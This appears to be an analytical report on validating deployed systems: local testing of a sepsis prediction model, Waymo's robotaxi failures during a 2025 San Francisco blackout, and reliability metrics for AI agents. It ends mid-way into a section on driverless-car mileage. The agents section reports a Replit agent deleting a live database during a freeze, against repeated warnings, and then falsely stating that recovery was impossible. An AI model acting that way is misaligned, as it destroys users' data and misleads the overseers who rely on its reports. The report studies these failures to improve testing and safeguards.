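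Federal disclosure rules are loosening. From January 2025, certified health record software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to show users 31 facts about it. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) lists some of them, including the tool's intended population, training data, validation and monitoring plans. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a federal rule of October 2026 eliminates these "model cards". Most of the rule takes effect in late December.

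The government cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. A hospital that read "onset: when the clinician intervened" on a card would have had good reason to test the model before relying on it, even though the card could not have shown how the model would perform at Michigan. Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts.

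### What a local test should contain

Health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, Wong and colleagues note. A requirement for local testing should settle the following before anyone sees the results:

- Which definition of sepsis counts. Clinicians should check a sample of records against it, as Dutta and colleagues did with 35.
- When a patient's scores stop counting. The first order for a culture, a lactate test or antibiotics is a sensible cut-off, because after that the staff already suspect something.
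- The lowest acceptable sensitivity, and the largest number of alerts per septic patient that staff can handle, both at the threshold the hospital will really use. Patients who never had a usable score belong in the count.
- Separate results for the emergency department, the wards and intensive care. At Mass General Brigham the AUC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90, 0.82 and 0.76 respectively.
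- What triggers a new test. A software update or a new group of patients should, and so should a sharp change in weekly alerts.
- Who may switch the alerts off, and who decides that they can come back on.

Ideally the model first runs silently for a few months, storing its scores without showing them to anyone. Dutta and colleagues did this, so the new model's alerts could not influence the diagnoses used to evaluate them. A hospital that already depends on an older version can keep the older version's alerts on while the new one runs silently, although the old alerts will still affect what doctors order.

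### Which hospitals can afford it

A hospital with few septic patients needs a long time to measure the model's sensitivity precisely, and money can't easily shorten that time. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly $1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 / 0.05^2 \approx 370$ septic patients. Each of Mass General Brigham's two academic centres sees that many in about five weeks. Its two critical access hospitals (a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals) had 102 between them in five and a half months, so either one alone would need more than three years.

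Training a model locally is even harder. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters, which one of those small hospitals would take 20 years to accumulate. Those hospitals could use the model of the large system they belong to, and its AUC there was 0.89. An independent rural hospital does not have that option. It is also unlikely to employ data scientists, which an editorial published with the 2021 study said health systems would need.

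Such a hospital can still find out whether a model is failing badly. It sees about nine septic patients a month, few enough for a nurse or doctor to read every record. After five and a half months, it would have seen 51, and a model with 60% sensitivity should have caught about 31 of them. If the model had caught only 17, the number expected at the original version's 33% sensitivity, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Small hospitals could also pool their results, provided they use the same definition of sepsis and look at each site separately.

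Healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is partly persuasive for small hospitals, and developers could reasonably be required to supply the test software and publish results from hospitals of every size. But Epic's original figures came from the developer, and they didn't show how the model would perform with Michigan's patients and Michigan's definition of sepsis.

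## A shared shock: Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Epic's sepsis model did better in some hospitals than in others. Conditions can also change in a single place, within hours, for every copy of a system at once. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic signals went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Fortune quotes a resident who found five of them crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

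The worst disruption to Waymo's service came hours after the power failed. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later. Waymo (2026) gave its own timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides in driverless cars. It said its cars at first had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals. At about 3 pm it began calling cars back because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm the cars' requests for remote help rose well above normal, and at 5:55 pm Waymo suspended service. It resumed service in most areas the next day.

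### Cars that wait for an answer

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn to cross. In some cases the car also sends a request to a remote assistance worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The worker sends advice but doesn't steer the car. The car waits until the advice arrives, then usually drives on.

In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the blackout, Waymo wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog. Waymo did not say how long the cars had waited before crossing, so some of the crossings may have followed a long delay.

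Waymo treated its data on stopped cars as confidential, then released some of it in January. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, puts the retrievals at 63 or more. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate.

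SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) shows the effects on the city more clearly. City agencies identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and they believe many more went unrecorded. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters sent to the burning substation had to move another out of their way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. In the end the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive. In June 2025, dispatchers had also spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

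### Why one car's record says little about the fleet

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, the failure of many units at once from one shared cause. Testing units one at a time can easily miss it. As an invented example, suppose each of 800 cars has a 0.1% chance of getting stuck in any hour, independently of the others. Ten or more would get stuck in the same hour about once in 8,000 years. Now add one five-hour blackout a year, in which a fifth of the cars get stuck each hour. A car that ran all year would get stuck about ten times instead of nine, which would be hard to notice in its record, but 160 cars would get stuck in each hour of the blackout.

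Waymo's cars were affected by the same outage, used the same software to determine when to send a request, and relied on the same staff to answer. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*) noticed in photographs that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the software handles each car separately. A car can block an ambulance without hitting anything, so Waymo's crash statistics, which a later section examines, would not show these problems.

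### How the queue grows

Suppose that ten workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they clear 20 a minute. If 25 arrive every minute, the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour 300 requests are waiting. A new request then waits 15 minutes, because the staff must first clear the 300 ahead of it. In general, if $a$ requests arrive and staff clear $c$ each minute, with $a$ larger than $c$, a request that arrives after $t$ minutes waits

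$$W = \frac{(a-c)\,t}{c}$$

minutes. Here the wait passes two minutes after only eight minutes. Three more workers would prevent the queue from forming, and so would software that sent a fifth fewer requests. A service can therefore run smoothly for years just below its limit and fail soon after crossing it.

A backlog remains after Waymo suspends service. If requests fall to ten a minute after the first hour, staff need another half hour to clear it. This may help explain why the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, though the cars also had to get through dark intersections to reach their depots. A real queue would grow less steadily, because a car that is already waiting sends no new request, while the jam it causes may lead other cars to send one.

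### Staff, signal or software

Too few staff, a lost connection and overcautious software could each have produced the jam. On staffing, Waymo stated in *Advice not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide in mid-February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That may be enough when few cars need help at once. At a city hearing in March, the company declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars in operation. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based event response team could move a stopped car.

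Several experts suspected that the blackout had cut off mobile phone service, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). This may have affected some cars, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause if Waymo's account is right, because a car with no connection could not have added a request to the backlog.

The evidence that the software sent too many requests is better, because it comes from Waymo. The company had set its confirmation rules "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days and was adjusting them to its current scale. An unnecessary request causes little trouble when only a few dozen cars are on the road. Smith raised two other possibilities. The cars may have rejected the advice they received, and poor handling of the queue may have made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have. Waymo has since introduced a way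 to rank problems by urgency, which lends some support to the second possibility.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, called the episode an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. In his view, Waymo let more cars run than it could help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having problems. The timeline mostly supports him. Firefighters encountered the blocked road near the substation at about 2:20 pm, and Waymo suspended service nearly an hour after the surge in requests. But an earlier suspension could have made it harder for people to get home, since the blackout had also disrupted trains.

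But management and software are hard to separate here, because the software made the cars wait in the road. Smith argues that a car may not belong in level 4, the industry's category for cars that can reach safety without human help, if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't. In any case, remote staff are part of the deployed system, and a test of the driving software alone would have missed the staff shortage. Senator Markey's office (2026), which questioned seven companies, concluded that these workers have an "important and little-understood role" in safe operation.

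### Waymo's answer and fixes

Waymo told the commission in January that the blackout had been a "novel challenge" and raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, disagreed. "This is not an edge case," she told Axios. "California loses power all the time." Waymo's confirmation rules had worked in smaller outages, so the scale may well have been new to the company, but a larger outage was easy to foresee. By the March hearing, Waymo was taking "full responsibility for the communication gaps" during the blackout.

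Waymo had also added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there no longer need to send a request before crossing, as a Waymo director explained in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the city's supervisors were not convinced these changes were enough.

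Marking the region is probably the most effective of these changes, because cars then send fewer requests. But it also removes a check that Waymo had added to stop cars from entering an intersection when they shouldn't. In December, police directed traffic by hand at some dark intersections, where a car following the four-way-stop rule could drive against an officer's signal. The change therefore needs revalidation, with tests at such intersections. Waymo's filing gives no results from tests of this kind.

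### What regulators required in 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules in April 2026. It had been drafting them since 2024, so they were not simply a response to the blackout. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists training and licensing standards for remote staff and a requirement to prepare a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the cars, software and operations are safe. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. This rule would have helped at one December fire where a Waymo blocked a fire engine, but only if the car could have left without waiting for remote staff.

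Since 1 July, companies have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The rule directly addresses the 53-minute call, but it does not limit how long a car may wait for an answer from the company's own staff. A company could comply by moving workers from the cars' queue to the phones.

The reporting rule has a similar gap. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must report when a car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it, and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. Of the 1,593 long stops in December, about 1,530 ended with the car driving on, so companies would not have to report them. The utilities commission does collect data on stops of two minutes or more, but San Francisco has not been able to see the details because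 Waymo claims they are confidential.

San Francisco had gone further, asking for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint drills to test them. Koopman and Cummings also want extra permit conditions for large fleets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The commission has left such policy questions to a proceeding that was still open in August. That month its staff approved Waymo's expansion to more of California, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review. They did ask Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions, and accepted its description.

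The DMV can now limit how many cars a company runs, and where and when it runs them. Previously it could only suspend or revoke the whole permit. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

### Later shocks

No later blackout appears to have tested the fix for dark signals, but two other events caused trouble for many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and marking a blackout region would not have helped them. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

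On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets around the Bay Area. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 am. This was closer to what Koopman had recommended, but several cars still blocked traffic. The early reduction may have prevented worse disruption, but the reports don't show how much difference it made.

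### A requirement for the whole fleet

A requirement should first state how many simultaneous requests the company can handle, and how quickly. If 829 cars each sent one request within ten minutes, staff would receive about 83 a minute. At 30 seconds each, answering them would take 42 workers doing nothing else, more than half of the 70 or so that Waymo had on duty worldwide in February. The company could test its capacity by replaying the 20 December requests to an ordinary shift, at double speed to allow for a larger fleet, and counting how many the staff answer within a minute. Two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author had proposed requiring robotaxi companies to join broadly similar emergency simulations.

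The requirement also needs to include a safe response when a car can't reach staff. For example, after a minute without an answer, the car might have to clear the intersection and park out of traffic. The same rule would work whether the network was down or the staff were busy. Testers could check it on a closed road by switching off the traffic signals and disconnecting a few cars. Finding enough parking would be harder, because hundreds of cars looking for a kerb at once could block streets that fire engines need. The company and the city should therefore agree on parking places in advance.

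Finally, operators should have a written rule for when to suspend service, so that nobody has to decide this during the emergency. For example, they could stop new rides once the average wait for remote help passes two minutes. In the queue above, that happens after eight minutes, with 40 requests waiting. If new requests then fell to ten a minute, staff could clear the backlog in four minutes. After 55 minutes, about as long as Waymo took to suspend service, 275 requests would be waiting, and clearing them would take nearly half an hour. Operators should also include a second depot in the rule, since some of Waymo's own facilities had lost power two hours before the surge began.

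## AI agents: measuring whether the same task succeeds every time

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted an app's live database without permission. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building the app with the agent, which came from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", a period when nothing in the live system should have changed.

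### The missing safeguards

According to SaaStr, Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. But Replit had no setting to enforce a freeze, and no mode in which a user could discuss plans with the agent without letting it edit the app. A bigger problem was that the app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The agent had direct access to that database, so a failed experiment could destroy live records.

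Backups existed. Neon's *Replit App History* had already described how Replit saved an app's code and data together at each checkpoint, and The Stack quotes Replit documentation saying that a rollback covered database changes. The agent nevertheless wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was therefore impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data himself. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain the false claim.

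The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries returned nothing. Like any explanation a model writes afterwards, that statement doesn't establish why it ran the command. Most of the public account comes from Lemkin and from posts by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. NDTV quotes Masad promising a refund and a postmortem.

### What Replit changed

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Separating the databases matters most because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read live data only through a read-only copy.

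The agent can still delete live data in one way. If it deletes a table from the development database, publishing the app deletes that table from production too. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. This check is sensible, but many of Replit's users are not programmers and may not understand the warning. Some databases also remained shared for almost a year. On Replit's older infrastructure, a copy of an app kept using the original app's database until Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026.

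Users can now return a production database to a chosen moment, according to Replit's database guide. Doing so removes records that customers added after that moment from the live database, so it still matters how soon someone notices a deletion. Replit also offers daily backups, and asks the user to type "restore" before switching to one.

### Two agents with the same average

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the Replit deletion as an example of the gap between agents' benchmark scores and their behaviour in use. The Princeton team argues that an average success rate leaves out most of what a user needs to know.

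Take two invented agents and ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same eight tasks and always fails the other two. Agent B solves each task 80% of the time. Both average 80%, but they differ on what the team calls outcome consistency:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. Agent A therefore scores 1, and agent B scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$.

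| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Expected share of tasks solved five times out of five | 80% | 33% |
| Expected share of tasks solved at least once in five | 80% | 99.97% |

The value of 0.36 requires knowing agent B's true success rate. With five runs per task, the formula would give B about 0.49 on average, because results usually vary less across a few runs than across many. Even an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

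The last two rows of the table have standard names. The chance that all of $k$ attempts at a task succeed is pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is pass@k. *WRIT* (2026) gives the usual way to estimate the first:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q} \binom{c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

where $Q$ is the set of tasks, $n$ is the number of runs of each, and $c_i$ is the number that succeed on task $i$. If four of five runs succeed, there are ten ways to pick three of the runs, and four of those contain only successes. The estimate for $k = 3$ is 40%.

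Agent B is the better choice when a program can check each result and a failed attempt does no harm. For example, a developer could let it keep rewriting code until it passes its tests. Agent A is better for issuing refunds, because a second attempt comes after the customer has already received the wrong amount. A company can also learn which two tasks not to give agent A.

### The twelve metrics

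Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries assess reliability, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

| Concern | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often |
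| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and other resource use vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Wording | Accuracy when users phrase the same request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
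| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The robustness metrics are ratios. For faults, the team divides accuracy with faults by normal accuracy and caps the result at 1:

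$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% because of faults scores 0.9, and so does one whose accuracy falls from 40% to 36%. The ratio isolates the effect of the faults, but someone choosing between these agents also needs the accuracy figures.

For calibration, the team sorts tasks into $B$ groups by the agent's stated confidence:

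$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks are in group $b$, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of them that succeed, and $\bar{c}_b$ is their average confidence. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on half its tasks and 60% on the rest, and succeeds 60% of the time on both. The first half is off by 0.3 and the second by nothing, so the score is 0.85.

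A user can't tell from good calibration alone which results to check. If agent B states 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same when it fails as when it succeeds. The discrimination metric detects this. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and it is the only metric the team uses to represent predictability in the overall score.

### Why safety stays out of the average

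The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has its own score:

$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

The first bracket is the share of tasks with a violation. The second is the average severity of those tasks, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

Suppose an agent deletes a live database in one task out of a hundred and breaks no rules in the other 99. Compliance is 0.99, harm is 0, and the safety score is 0.99. If the agent scored 0.8 on each of the other three concerns, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to 0.85. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score and propose treating any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

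That solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits minor violations in four tasks out of a hundred also scores 0.99. The team's separate counts of violations by severity are more useful because they would distinguish the two agents.

### How the team tested 15 models

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. The team tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and tau-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web searches, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Tau-bench simulates customer service, and the team used its airline tasks, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds under company rules. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team kept only the remaining 26.

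Each agent attempted each task five times. It also received five paraphrases of each task, which GPT-4o had written with abbreviations and typos to resemble real typing. In the environment test, the team renamed data fields and changed formats, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then searched the logs for violations such as skipping an identity check or refunding more than the customer had paid.

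Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to see how a system handles them. The team's software injected a fault into each tool call with a probability of 0.2. Three in ten of these faults were timeouts, and most of the others were server errors, refusals because of too many requests, and lost connections. In a few cases, the tool returned incomplete, garbled or empty data.

This test may have been easier than it looks. The paper describes the agent retrying after a fault, but in its pseudocode the software that wraps each call does the retrying. That software makes up to three attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three fail 10.5% of the time, so a fault would reach the agent in about 2% of calls. In a task with ten calls, the agent would have about a one in five chance of encountering a fault.

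### What improved and what did not

Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. These results come from the conference version of the paper, which corrects an error in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. Incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violations.

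Outcome consistency remained low. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but take them in a different order. On GAIA, the resources they used varied widely. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. Even on tau-bench, only the confidence ratings from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 helped much in identifying failures.

Most models did nearly as well with injected faults and changed formats as without them, but some did much worse when a request was worded differently. These drops were larger on GAIA than on the airline tasks. The team suggests this is because an airline task allows only a few valid actions, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the automatic clean-up removed only stray formatting and very short texts, so some of the drop may come from paraphrases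 that left out a detail.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that this is because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Another possible explanation is that the formula scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. If a model goes from solving each task 10% of the time to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, even though the model has improved. Pass^5 does not have this problem, because it rises from almost 0% to 3%.

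### How much weight the results can bear

The finding that reliability barely improved is weaker than the separate findings about consistency and wording, because two-ninths of the overall score had little room to rise. That portion comes from the scores for handling faults and changed formats, which were already close to 1 in most models.

The settings also differed between models. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, to leave only the variation that comes from the serving stack. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran at their defaults. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so the difference in settings could make them look less consistent than older ones, although the defaults are what customers get.

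Twenty-six tasks are also few. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate $\bar{p}$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of tasks, $N$ is the number of runs of each, $\rho$ is the agent's true success rate on a task, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of that rate between tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. With 26 tasks and five runs, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for an agent like B and 7.8 for one like A, and a thousand runs would not reduce the second figure. The formula treats the tasks as a random sample of the work that matters. If they aren't, Milletarì and Kundu point out, extra attempts don't help with that either.

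Rabanser and colleagues ran each benchmark with a single harness, so their results describe those combinations of model and harness. The Claude Code faults of 2026 showed how much a harness can change the same model's behaviour. The team plans to test widely used harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

The safety results depend on an AI judge, GPT-4o, whose verdicts can vary too. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 made the same set of comparisons between agents three times, and all three verdicts agreed in 76.3% of cases. GPT-4o had a different task, finding broken rules, so this figure suggests only that its verdicts may vary. The team's formula also makes violations look milder than the judge rated them. GPT-4o was instructed to score the exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 out of 10, a range labelled "high", but the formula gives such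 scores the medium weight of 0.5.

### Newer models and twenty attempts

A larger experiment avoids several of these problems. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 office tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal IT and staff support, and ran each task 20 times. Software compares the records at the end of each run with the required result, so a run fails if the agent changes anything it shouldn't. An AI model plays the customer or employee, who is always cooperative and never changes their mind, which makes the tasks easier than real service work.

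The last column below shows the share of a model's successful runs that came from tasks it never failed. It is the third column divided by the second.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 | Successes from tasks it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5 is about nine points ahead of Kimi K3 on average success, but the number of tasks it solved on every run is well over twice Kimi K3's. Claude Opus 5 is closer to agent A, and Kimi K3 is closer to agent B. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of tasks at least once, so a demonstration showing only its best run on each task would make it look excellent.

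Smaller studies report similar gaps. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found that a Claude Sonnet model solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but solved only 12 of them in all five.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the measured amount of variation differed between two rounds with the same settings. Results varied on 25% of the 87 tasks in one round and on 46% of a subset of 50 in the other. A single round of repeats may therefore not be enough to measure how inconsistent an agent is.

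Repeated runs also help distinguish inconsistency from inability. On one group of 48 analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% at least once in three attempts and 31% all three times. In another category, 11 of 13 agents did not solve a single task all three times. Retrying would help little with tasks that an agent almost never solves.

Training can make success more repeatable. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes agents that learned to operate a computer's command line from recordings of a stronger model. The agent trained on the shortest recordings solved 24 tasks at least once, but it solved 15 of them in only one or two of eight attempts. Training on longer recordings mostly turned such occasional successes into frequent ones, probably because short recordings rarely include the long stretches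 of trial and correction that hard tasks need.

### Two objections

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs separate attention as models improve. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but point out that agents are far from that and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. An agent like B would need a 99.5% success rate on each attempt to have a 90% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. The results for Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 support the argument less decisively, because the more accurate model was also more reliable. But it led by nine points in average success and by 30 points in tasks solved every time, so the average alone would have badly understated the difference.

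The other objection is that variety is sometimes desirable. A brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would be little use, and an agent that knows several routes to a goal may cope better when one is blocked. This is a good argument against rewarding agents for taking the same actions in the same order, which counts for one-ninth of the overall score, though the team says users can leave that part out. The argument is weaker against outcome consistency, which records only success or failure, so ten different lists of good ideas would all count as successes.

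### Requirements that rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues propose stricter requirements for agents that act without review. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to a programmer who checks its work, but a poor choice for running a database unattended. They also suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends setting the minimum scores before the test runs begin and keeping the metrics separate, so that a good result on one can't hide a bad result on another.

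The thresholds below are invented, but they show how such a requirement could work.

| What the agent may do | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Draft code for a programmer to review | 80% average success, with confidence ratings that pick out most bad drafts |
| Act, if staff can reverse it | Change a hotel booking | 95% of tasks succeed in all ten runs, and staff can undo any change within an hour |
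| Act irreversibly | Delete customer records | No direct permission; a person approves each action |

The last row has no success rate because testing is a poor defence against rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their harm and wording tests could have revealed the Replit agent's weakness before release. That would require giving the agent a database it could destroy and running the test enough times for this to happen. If an agent deletes a database once in 1,000 tasks, five runs of 26 tasks have only a 12% chance of showing it. At that rate, a service that handles 10,000 tasks a day would have about ten deletions daily. The section on driverless cars discusses how much testing is needed to prove a very low failure rate.

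Removing a permission prevents an agent from misusing it, no matter how often the agent would otherwise have done so. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account".

In practice, a separate program, which the agent cannot override, checks each action against a list of what the agent may do. Replit's ban on changing the production database is a rule of this kind.

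An agent's access to systems and data is separate from its autonomy. In September 2025, Replit introduced an autonomy setting with four levels, from carrying out a task list to planning entirely without help (Replit, 2025). An agent on the highest level that can reach only a development database may be safer than one on the lowest level with access to live data. A requirement should therefore limit both access and autonomy.

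Testers can check these limits by instructing the agent to delete a production table, with a convincing reason and apparent approval from the owner, and confirming that the database refuses the command. They should also restore a backup with the agent switched off and time the recovery. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the backups, so nobody should rely on an agent's report of whether recovery is possible.

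Failure needs to be defined just as carefully, because Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally, after the agent had made valid changes to the records. A monitor that looked only for error messages or refused commands would have counted these runs as successes. Tests should compare all the final records, including those the agent had no reason to touch, with the records that should exist.

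An agent needs revalidation after a change to its model, harness or tools, ideally on the same tasks as before. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies the same kind of paired test as Kübler and colleagues to whether a task succeeds in every run. Suppose 12 tasks that used to succeed in every run now sometimes fail, while 3 that sometimes failed now succeed in every run. If the update had not changed the agent's reliability, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time, so the company should hold the update back until someone has looked at the 12 tasks.

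## Driverless cars: how many miles are needed to show that a system is safe

An agent that deletes a database once in 1,000 tasks can easily pass a short test, and road deaths are much rarer than that. In the United States, about one person dies for every 92 million miles driven, so a company needs a very large number of miles to show that its driverless cars do no worse. Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is enough to answer some questions about their safety, but not to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

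### How long a clean record has to be

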